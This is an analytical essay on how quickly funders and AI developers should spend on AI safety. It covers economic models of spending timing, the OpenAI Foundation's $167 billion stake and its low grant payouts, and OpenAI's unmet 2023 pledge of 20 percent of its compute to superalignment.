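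The argument for waiting is fragile even in global poverty, where nobody expects a sudden deadline. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which draws on data published in 2025, compares a 5.2 percent real return on shares with income growth of 2.62 percent a year among the world's poorest tenth. If *n* is 1, the value of a small donation grows by about 2.6 percent for each year of waiting. But the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes sets *n* at 1.59, as the post's author acknowledged in the comments. At that value the gain falls to about 1 percent, and a 1 percent yearly risk of losing the money would cancel it.

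Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, also objects that poor people who receive cash today could put it in the same index fund and earn the same return. If they would rather spend it, a donor who waits is overruling their judgment about when they need the money.

Trammell makes an exception for opportunities that are unusually good and won't last. He told Wiblin's team that people who expect AI to transform society within about a decade have such an opportunity now and should take it.

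### Two models of AI safety spending

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled that opportunity. They imagined a single funder in charge of all the money that donors had set aside for AI safety, which they put at $4 billion. Each year it can spend on research or on influence over the companies and governments that shape AGI, and it invests whatever is left. In its simplest form, with research only, the model is:

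- d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*
- d*R*/d*t* = *x*^*η*
- *U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*R*(*t*) − *R*₀))) d*t*

In the first line, the money *M* grows at the rate *r* and falls by yearly spending *x*. In the second, spending adds to a stock of research *R*, with diminishing returns because *η* is less than 1. The third adds up the chance of success over every date on which AGI might arrive. The probability of arrival at time *t* is *p*(*t*), and the fraction is the probability that things go well given the research done by then. That fraction is close to zero when research is far below a required level *R*₀, one half at *R*₀, and close to one far above it. The parameter *l* sets how steeply it rises. The funder chooses *x* to make *U* as large as possible.

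The full model has about forty inputs. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the money would grow by 20 percent a year at first and eventually by 8.5 percent, and that doubling research spending would speed up research by a factor of only 1.23. They expected influence to lose half its value in under three years and to become more expensive as more people competed for it. Then they varied the date of AGI and the difficulty of making it safe, and calculated the best average payout rate for 2022 to 2030:

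| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25 percent | 30 percent | 35 percent |
| 2040 | 18 percent | 12 percent | 8 percent |
| 2050 | 15 percent | 10 percent | 5 to 6.5 percent |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3 percent.

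The difficulty of safety has opposite effects in the top and bottom rows. If safety is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder starts so far below *R*₀ that early spending barely changes the odds, so it does better to save until it can spend a large amount. If AGI is close, the funder doesn't have time to save first.

How much a funder loses by spending too slowly also varies widely with the date of AGI and the difficulty of safety. The best plan scored 39 percent higher than spending a steady 4 percent a year with a 2030 AGI date and medium difficulty, but less than 2 percent higher with a 2050 date and hard safety.

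Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, "sometimes no more". The $4 billion input turned out to be especially wrong, because more than half of the wealth from which he derived it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out. Donors who had waited for that money never got most of it. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but all nine cases in the table are above the estimated actual rate.

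Dickens got much lower rates from a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. His donors also act as a single donor, but they decide only once a decade how much to spend. They don't know in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. In the model, everyone dies if donors haven't funded enough research when AGI arrives. Otherwise, they can use their remaining money for other good purposes.

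With a median arrival date for AGI around 2050, as surveys then suggested, the best spending rate peaked at 3 percent a year. With a median a century away, the best rate was zero for fifty years and then about 1 percent. Even with a median ten years away, the best rate was 5 percent in the first decade, and 1 to 2 percent after that if AGI had not arrived.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the value of money after AGI. In Dickens's model, every dollar spent on safety leaves a dollar less for a future that may be wonderful, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about success and gets no value from leftover money. Dickens reports that in an earlier draft of his model, which also gave leftover money no value, the funder spent a far larger share of its budget each decade, sometimes all of it. Cook and Corlouer's assumption suits a fund reserved for safety,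 while Dickens's better suits a charity that also wants to cure diseases.

Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so donors who wait can catch up later without waste. Cook and Corlouer assume, more realistically, that a rushed year of spending produces much less than the same money spread over several years, which is a reason to start early.

### What closer dates do to the inputs

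In Cook and Corlouer's shortest timeline, the median date of AGI was eight years away. As of December 2026, the end of 2030 is only four years away, and Benton's guess is shorter, at a couple of years.

The single-funder formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The figures here assume that *n* is 1, that the chance of AGI is the same every year until it arrives, that safety money is useless afterwards, and that other risks add 1 percent to the discount rate. A funder whose median date for AGI is the end of 2045 should spend about 5 percent of its money a year, rising to 9 percent for 2035 and 18 percent for 2030. If the median is the end of 2027, the funder should spend roughly half its money in the coming year. Even the 2045 rate is about equal to the legal minimum payout for private foundations. A developer that tells the public to expect AGI within a few years has therefore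 given a strong reason not to defer its safety spending.

If *n* is below 1, the higher return on fast-growing AI shares is a reason to wait. Cook and Corlouer's estimate for research corresponds to an *n* of about 0.7. At that value, with a discount rate of 18 percent, the best payout rate is 23 percent if the fund earns 7 percent, but only 9 percent if it earns 40 percent. In their full model, however, faster growth raised the best rate, perhaps because a funder that expects to be much richer can spend freely now and still have plenty for later. In any case, nobody can count on a 40 percent return, as the fall in Anthropic's value soon after its listing showed.

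The best recent argument for holding money back comes from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). This rough research note compares what extra effort would achieve if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. If automation arrives by 2027, funders probably can't spend most of their money usefully in time, because there would be too few trained people and good projects. With more time, they could build new organizations and might eventually hire AI systems as safety researchers, which would let them spend huge sums quickly. Forethought concludes that to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, people who can do the work themselves should focus on the shorter end of a range of two to ten years, and funders on the longer end.

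A funder might accept this and still expect AGI by 2030, because money saved for the later scenarios is wasted if they never happen. Cook and Corlouer tested a similar bet on late dates and found it worthwhile only occasionally, for example when early spending had little chance of success and influence mattered less than research.

Forethought is concerned about absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field can use well in a given period. FreakTakes' *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* considers AI donors giving $50 billion a year, and notes that this would cover the budgets of about a hundred GiveWells. No field can absorb an increase of that size all at once. But capacity depends partly on earlier spending on training, laboratories and people to assess grants. Cook and Corlouer list this as a limitation of their model, which holds diminishing returns constant even though early grants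 could improve later ones.

When a reader asked about labor, Dickens ran his model with staff time in place of money. He assumed that recruiting and training could expand the workforce by 20 percent a year and that the median date of AGI was 2050. Under those assumptions, the best plan was to put all effort into recruiting and training until 2050. A funder in that position would postpone research but could spend on recruiting and training in the meantime. A shortage of good projects therefore doesn't justify leaving money idle if the funder could pay to create them.

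### When the funder is also the developer

Both models take the date of AGI as given. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that donors might delay it, for example by supporting laws that slow AI development, or speed it up by drawing attention to AI. They expected such effects to be small, which is reasonable for outside donors with $4 billion but much less so for a frontier developer, whose main activity is making AI more capable.

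Suppose a developer can grow slowly and leave the median date of AGI at 2035, or put everything into growth and bring the date forward to 2030. With *n* at 1, the higher return from fast growth does not change the best rate of safety spending, but the earlier date doubles that rate from 9 to 18 percent. On these assumptions, a developer should devote a larger share of its resources to safety while it races. Racing shortens the time available for safety work, and deferring the spending would leave much of that time unused.

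The arguments for winning first complicate this. If rivals will reach AGI by 2030 anyway, a careful company that slows down gains little time and loses influence. Safety research on the most capable models may also achieve more per dollar. A model of a developer's choices would have to include these effects, and growth could be the better choice if they were large enough. But influence won by leading the field may not last. Cook and Corlouer guess, for donors, that influence loses half its value in under three years, and a developer's lead can disappear at least as fast.

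Trammell said he was "a little wary of just calling everything investment" when charities describe ordinary spending as an investment in the future, and he proposed comparing the claimed benefits with what the money would earn in the market. For an AI developer, the relevant comparison is between a dollar spent on staying ahead and a dollar spent on safety now. To justify deferring safety spending, the developer would have to show that the dollar spent on staying ahead leads to more safety by the time AGI arrives, even after counting any time lost because that dollar sped up AGI.

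## The OpenAI Foundation: the largest US charity, with no payout floor

Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in one AI developer, so the choice between growth now and spending now affects nearly everything it owns. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice the net assets of the Gates Foundation Trust. No law requires the OpenAI Foundation to spend any particular share of that wealth.

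### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and any profit above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the two. The company would have run its own business, and the nonprofit would have made grants in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

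The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year before they let a revised plan go ahead. OpenAI announced the result on October 28, 2025, and describes it in *Our structure*. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

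The Foundation also got a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years. The 2025 valuation put OpenAI at $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040, ignoring any new shares it issues. The warrant yields nothing for charity before then. Not For Private Gain is a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public might be better off with caution.

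The group couldn't tell whether the Foundation had gained financially overall. The Foundation's stake was much larger than the $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025. But it had given up its claim to all profits above the caps, and OpenAI hadn't published the details of those caps or the number of shares the warrant might bring.

The Foundation controls the company through a special share of Class N stock, separate from its 26 percent stake. This share lets the Foundation appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

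### What the attorneys general required

Rob Bonta, the California Attorney General (2025), signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27. His Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, which Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced the next day. Not For Private Gain counted 20 conditions. Among other things:

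- In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The chair of the Safety and Security Committee can't be a director of the company, and within a year a second Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
- The company must report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.
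- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights.
- Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter.

None of the conditions that Not For Private Gain describes requires the Foundation to spend anything. The group treats the $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience as an OpenAI announcement rather than one of those conditions. The attorneys general would have a specific promise to enforce if OpenAI tried to weaken the Foundation's control without notice, but if the Foundation let its money grow for ten years, they would have to rely on the directors' general duty to serve the charity's mission. A board could satisfy that duty by spending far less than 5 percent of its assets a year.

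The conditions might still lead to some safety spending inside the company. The committee can require "mitigation measures" before a release, and these could be expensive. But it would have to require them case by case, and Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can supervise a company with thousands of employees unless the committee gets its own full-time staff.

### $167 billion in assets, $41 million in grants

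The New York Times drew attention to the size of the Foundation's holdings in December 2026. EconoTimes divides the $167 billion total into about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. Dobler (2026) points out in *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation* that little of this is available as cash.

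The Foundation's 2025 grants totaled about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. A 5 percent payout on its $167 billion in assets would have been $8.35 billion, about 200 times as much.

That ratio is too harsh on the Foundation. It received the stake with only nine weeks of the year left, and nobody can sell $140 billion of shares in a private company in nine weeks. The warrant can't pay for any grants yet. The payout rule for private foundations makes some allowance for problems of this kind, so the choice of base matters a great deal:

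| Base for a 5 percent payout | Required payout |
|---|---|
| All interests in OpenAI at the end of 2025 | $8.35 billion |
| Equity only, without the warrant | $7.0 billion |
| Equity only, after the cash allowance and the largest discount for shares that are hard to sell | $6.2 billion |
| All interests, but counted only for the 65 days after the restructuring | $1.5 billion |

The last figure is the fairest for 2025, although it leaves out the value of the nonprofit's earlier interest in the company. A private foundation would also have had until the end of 2026 to pay it, so the $41 million is little evidence of whether the Foundation is deferring its spending. 2026 is a better test because the Foundation has held the stake throughout. If the shares kept their value, a private foundation in its position would owe $6 billion to $8 billion for 2026, payable by the end of 2027.

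### What the Foundation has promised since

Taylor (2026) announced in March, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Part of this would count toward the $25 billion, which still has no timetable. At $1 billion a year, paying it would take 25 years. The $25 billion is only 15 percent of what the Foundation had at the end of 2025.

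In August the Foundation said it was "well on our way" to the first billion. In December the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported, in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. TMTPost attributes these figures to the tax filing for 2025, which can't cover those months, so they probably come from the Foundation itself. If the figures are right, the Foundation reached its target for commitments early and gave far more in 2026 than in 2025. The $1 billion is still only about 0.6 percent of its end-2025 assets.

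Much of the money is for purposes other than safety:

| Program | Amounts announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Community grants | $50 million from the 2025 fund and another $50 million for 2026 | General support for local nonprofits |
| Life sciences | A first $100 million in April 2026 | Alzheimer's and other diseases, open health data |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million in preparation after April 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |

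Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's giving in 2025 went to safety. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 community organizations that December, nearly all of the year's $41 million. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) mentions recipients that train young people for technology jobs, support veterans' mental health and teach people about AI. These may be excellent grants, but they do almost nothing to make AI systems safer, and a payout floor would have counted them in full.

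Even the resilience program covers more than alignment and other narrowly defined safety work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as one part of a larger task. The program therefore also pays for defenses against engineered pathogens, protection for organizations that can't afford good cybersecurity, and research on how AI affects children. Some of these defenses, such as cleaner indoor air, would help in an epidemic even if AI played no part in causing it. One can defend all this spending as guarding against harm from AI, but its breadth makes the $130 million hard to compare with a developer's budget for alignment research.

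Neither Taylor nor Zaremba says how the $25 billion will be divided between curing diseases and resilience, or how much of the resilience money will go to model safety. The Foundation could spend the full $25 billion as promised and still put most of it into curing diseases.

The money the Foundation does spend on model safety could be especially useful, because Zaremba wants to fund independent institutions that evaluate models, and evaluators paid from a developer's own budget wouldn't be credibly independent. But Zaremba co-founded OpenAI. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation may avoid research likely to find expensive faults in OpenAI's models, and favor job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT.

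### Why no payout floor applies

The new name led some commentators to suspect that the nonprofit had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. In general, an organization qualifies either through its activities, as schools and hospitals do, or by getting enough of its support from the public. The usual test of public support covers gifts and income over five years. A rise in the price of shares a charity already owns doesn't count as support, so even an enormous holding doesn't by itself turn a public charity into a private foundation.

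Reclassification would subject the Foundation to the payout floor, the tax on investment income and the limit on business holdings, which might cause the most trouble. If its insiders owned no shares, the Foundation would have to reduce its ordinary stake from 26 percent to 20 percent by disposing of about $32 billion of stock at the end-2025 value. The Class N share could be harder to keep, because tax regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and this one share can appoint the entire board. A change of tax class that forced the Foundation to spend might therefore take away its power to stop a dangerous release. Legislators who wanted the spending without that risk would need a payout rule without the ownership limit.

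### Three futures and one recommendation

The day after Taylor's announcement, David Manheim argued in *$1 billion is not enough* (2026) that the Foundation should give away tens of billions of dollars every year. He valued its stake at more than $150 billion and reached the same conclusion for each of three possible futures for the company.

Suppose first that OpenAI keeps improving its products gradually and becomes much more valuable. The Foundation's shares would gain value far faster than 5 percent a year, so it would accumulate wealth even if it paid out the 5 percent a year required of private foundations. Manheim thinks it would be irresponsible not to spend a large part of the increase.

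Michael Townsend, commenting on the post, drew the opposite conclusion from the same scenario. He asked whether grantees would rather have $100 now or $10,000 in six years, and expected many to choose the $10,000. Manheim answered that at such a growth rate, the Foundation could give away $20 billion a year and reduce its eventual endowment, otherwise $15 trillion, by only about 13 percent. That is roughly right if it makes each gift at the end of the year. If it gives at the start of the year, it ends up with about $11.3 trillion, a quarter less than if it gave nothing.

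Either way the Foundation would have more than it could easily spend, as Manheim says. But its grantees would have received $120 billion early and forgone up to $3.7 trillion later, about thirty times as much. That trade makes sense only if early dollars do far more good, because the best projects are still unfunded or because time is running out. The growth rate is also hard to believe, since a hundredfold rise would make OpenAI worth more than $50 trillion. In March Manheim could point to revenue that was tripling yearly, but EconoTimes reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below the company's projections.

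In Manheim's second future, OpenAI builds AI powerful enough to transform the world. The Foundation becomes extremely rich but has little left to do, because the technology is already curing diseases and ending poverty. Money saved for that future is therefore mostly wasted. Since OpenAI expects AGI within about five years, Manheim thinks the Foundation should plan to spend everything within a decade.

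The single-funder formula supports him, at least for money meant for safety. It gave a spending rate of 18 percent a year for a median AGI date at the end of 2030. At that rate, the Foundation would spend roughly $25 billion of its equity in one year, the same amount it has promised to spend without setting a date. Even the 5 percent from Dickens's more cautious model would be $7 billion.

Townsend raised a better objection here, that if AGI makes OpenAI astronomically valuable, the Foundation is "sitting on humanity's endowment" and spending it beforehand could be very costly. Manheim replied that the company itself has a duty to benefit everyone, so the Foundation's wealth would no longer matter. He takes OpenAI's account of itself at face value because, he says, he is arguing from the views it professes. Someone who doubts that a company with private shareholders will spread the gains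 of AGI has reason to want the public's 26 percent kept intact, but would also need to trust the Foundation's board to distribute the money afterwards.

The remaining possibility is that AI is a bubble or that OpenAI falls behind. In that case the shares are worth more today than they ever will be again, so the Foundation should sell many of them. Manheim's case is strongest here, because the Foundation can't know beforehand that this will happen, and selling is the only protection against it. A fall of about 43 percent, like Anthropic's after its listing, would cut the Foundation's equity by about $60 billion, more than twice its $25 billion commitment.

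### How fast a new foundation can give

Tobias Häberli, another commenter, agreed that it would be bad if the Foundation were still paying out less than 5 percent several years from now, but thought Manheim was asking for too much too soon. Coefficient Giving, a large and experienced grantmaker, directed about $4 billion from 2014 to mid-2025 and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. Häberli didn't consider $1 billion a timid start for a new organization. He wanted the Foundation to announce aggressive targets, such as 5 percent of its assets by 2028.

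Manheim answered that this was the Foundation's second year, and that it didn't have to build everything itself. It could give through Coefficient Giving, the Gates Foundation or GiveWell while it hired its own staff. GiveWell funds programs that save a life for around $5,000. With ten times as much money, it could accept programs that cost, say, $6,000 per life saved and fund many more. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, could use additional billions. Häberli's 2028 target would come too late by OpenAI's own forecast, since the company expects to have AGI by about then.

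Häberli wondered whether the rest of the board shared the forecasts of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If they don't, slower spending may be consistent with their beliefs. Manheim conceded that this was a good point, but thought that directors with longer timelines should have been restraining Altman's ever larger bets on scaling.

The Foundation's record since then supports both men. In August 2026 it described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 positions, including one to run grant operations. Yet, if TMTPost is right, the team approved as much in eight months as Coefficient Giving had in its best years. Limited capacity was a good reason not to spend $8 billion in 2026, but it is a worse reason for having no schedule at all, since potential grantees could use a schedule to decide how many people to train.

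However, Manheim's answer on capacity works much better for global health than for AI safety. The organizations he names could spend billions on bed nets or cash transfers, but nobody has a comparable list of safety projects ready to use $10 billion. He also doesn't want the Foundation to save for alignment research, or even fund it. He thinks the Foundation should insist that the company do this work, to which the company pledged a fifth of its computing power in 2023. The Foundation could therefore follow all his advice and spend nothing on the safety of OpenAI's models.

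### Who would decide to sell

The Foundation would have to sell shares to give away tens of billions of dollars, and most of the directors who would decide on the sale also have an interest in the share price as members of the company's board. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together.

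In July 2026 two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI. He sits only on the Foundation's board and observes the company's board meetings without a vote. His appointment gives the Foundation the second such director that the attorneys general required. But if nobody has left, nine of its eleven directors still serve on both boards.

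As Foundation directors, these nine should ask whether the charity has too much of its money in one company and how soon to spend it. But they are also directors of that company, and have good reason not to announce, just before a stock market listing, that its largest charitable shareholder is selling. The attorneys general require them to attend yearly training on their separate duties, which may help a conscientious director notice the conflict but doesn't remove it.

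Manheim recognized that a sale might push down the price and hurt employees and investors, but said that protecting them isn't the Foundation's responsibility. He also argued that if a sale could make the price collapse, the shares must have been overvalued, which is too strong. Large blocks of sound stock often sell at a discount because few buyers want that much at once, and the payout rule for private foundations allows for such a discount for this reason. The Foundation could reduce the problem by selling gradually on a published schedule, so that buyers wouldn't take each sale as a sign of lost confidence.

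Selling shares would threaten the Foundation's control of OpenAI much less than it seems. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), write that the Foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares and still control the board through the Class N share. The ordinary shares do add some protection. If they carry the same votes as everyone else's, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes now takes about 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes. Selling $25 billion of stock at the end-2025 value would cut the Foundation's stake to about 21 percent and lower that threshold to about 85 percent. Even if the other shareholders reached it, they could remove only a third of the board in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

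Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of dozens of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups that spent more than a year urging the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* describes the precedent they cite, Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent owner could sell OpenAI shares without worrying about the company's plans. It might also hold on to them, as other foundations have done with their founders' stock, and it would lack the present Foundation's authority to stop a release unless it also received the Class N share.

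OpenAI defends the present arrangement by arguing that the charity's resources should grow with the company. The new structure lets the company raise the capital it needs, and the Foundation's shares gain value along with everyone else's. OpenAI says the Foundation is positioned to become "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. On paper, the Foundation has already gained, since its equity was worth about $10 billion more at the end of 2025 than OpenAI had estimated two months earlier. But a charity's beneficiaries gain only when it spends. In its write-up of an October 2025 discussion with two of its executives, OpenAI also promised a nonprofit able to start putting its resources to work "immediately".

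A stock market listing would make that easier. By July 2026 OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork, and Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the company's valuation could reach $1 trillion. EyesOnOpenAI asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. The coalition complains, among other things, that no independent appraiser confirmed that 26 percent was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up, so a court might later order the company to hand over more shares. OpenAI says the Foundation's directors had advice from independent financial advisers. California's attorney general has told the coalition that his office is still investigating OpenAI.

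At a valuation of $1 trillion, the Foundation's 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion, or somewhat less if the company issued new shares first. Existing owners usually agree not to sell for several months after a listing. After that period, the Foundation could sell shares on any trading day at a public price, and a 5 percent annual payout would be $13 billion.

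## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power

Two years before the restructuring, OpenAI promised some of its own computing power, or compute, to safety. The company divides compute among its teams every quarter, so it could keep this promise without a stock market listing or a willing buyer. The pledge is therefore an unusually clear test of whether a developer will keep a voluntary promise of safety spending while it is still racing its competitors.

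### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive within the decade and admitted it did not know how to control them. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

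OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. It called the Superalignment team its main research bet but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

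OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so later purchases did not increase the pledge. It was easy to mistake this for a larger promise. The South China Morning Post, for example, left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years".

### How much the base matters

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, and its fleet of chips then doubled every year. Even with the base fixed at 100, the promise could mean a fifth of those original chips for all four years, or a fifth of one year's compute spread over four years. The table compares both with a fifth of whatever the company owns each year:

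| Year | Whole fleet | A fifth of the original chips, every year | A fifth of one year's compute, spread over four | A fifth of each year's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20 percent) | 5 (5 percent) | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10 percent) | 5 (2.5 percent) | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5 percent) | 5 (1.3 percent) | 80 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5 percent) | 5 (0.6 percent) | 160 |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **80 (5.3 percent)** | **20 (1.3 percent)** | **300 (20 percent)** |

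The most generous interpretation of the pledge gives safety researchers fifteen times as much computing power as the least generous one. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

OpenAI's actual computing capacity grew faster than this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, the company had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024, and expected 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2 percent of what it expected to have in 2025. A fifth of the 2025 capacity would have been 0.38 gigawatts. Gigawatts measure electricity use, and newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so a team that kept its 2023 chips would have had an even smaller share of the computation.

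### What the team received

Less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. In May 2024 OpenAI told the remaining members of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023.

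The Superalignment team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down, even though it was getting far less than the promised share. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The pledge might have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

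Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other members of the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman and the staff forced his return. Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work, and the team had nobody else with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OODA Loop, a technology news site, carried a similar complaint from a member of the team, who may have been one of Kahn's sources.

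In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, they put the team's share of computing power at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Altman told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

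A team of 25 may not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute in its first year, but that can't explain why executives refused the team's requests when it was using so little. A more likely reason is that every chip had another use. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said the company could have grown faster with more compute, so giving chips to the safety team would have slowed its growth.

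### From one team to the whole company

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honor the pledge and what steps it was taking (U.S. Senate, 2024). If it would not, they wanted to know what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Two of the senators, Angus King and Peter Welch, had earlier pressed donor-advised funds and universities to spend faster.

OpenAI replied to the senators within about two weeks that it continued to uphold the commitment, which it said was always meant to apply to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific ...". Altman said the same in public. OpenAI did not tell the senators how much compute safety work had received, and it described the pledge's four years as "a multi-year period".

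This answer spread the compute across more teams and more kinds of safety work, and only the first change fits the original announcement. OpenAI had written in 2023 that many teams would contribute, so it never literally promised all the compute to Sutskever and Leike. But it had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence. The same announcement described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation and bias, as separate and additional. If the 20 percent covers safety efforts across the company, OpenAI can count work it was already doing when it made the promise.

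There is a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers across teams. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research arm, though he thinks critics have good reason to be skeptical. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, and they gave more weight to the models in development than to theories about future ones. If safety work happens in many teams, one team's budget is a poor measure of it, and nobody can check the promise unless the company adds up the work in all of them.

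Nobody can yet prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the four years run until July 2027. Even the 1 to 2 percent reported in the New Yorker would fit the loosest schedule that Kahn's source described, which left most of the compute for the end.

Waiting has also made the pledge very easy to keep. If OpenAI owes a fifth of one year's compute at the 2023 level, it could deliver the entire amount by letting safety researchers use all of its 2025 computing power for eight days. If it owes a fifth of the 2023 chips for four years, it would need about a month. A foundation that defers its grants usually has more to give later, but the amount OpenAI owed stayed the same while the company grew, so the pledge became a smaller share of its computing power.

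### Why the promise did not bind

The payout rule for private foundations settles most of the points that OpenAI left open:

| | Private foundations | OpenAI's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Market value of investment assets over the year | Compute "secured to date", with no amount given |
| Qualifying spending | Defined in the tax code | Superintelligence alignment, later safety in general |
| Schedule | 5 percent for each year, due by the end of the next | Four years, with no minimum for any one year |
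| Reporting | Yearly public tax filing | No accounts of compute use |
| Outside enforcer | Federal tax authority | None |
| Penalty | 30 percent of the shortfall, then 100 percent | None |

The lack of a schedule probably did the most damage while the team existed. An executive who refused Leike chips could always suppose that the company would make up the difference later, so each small refusal looked compatible with the promise. If the pledge had set a minimum for each quarter, Leike could have pointed to a shortfall in the autumn of 2023.

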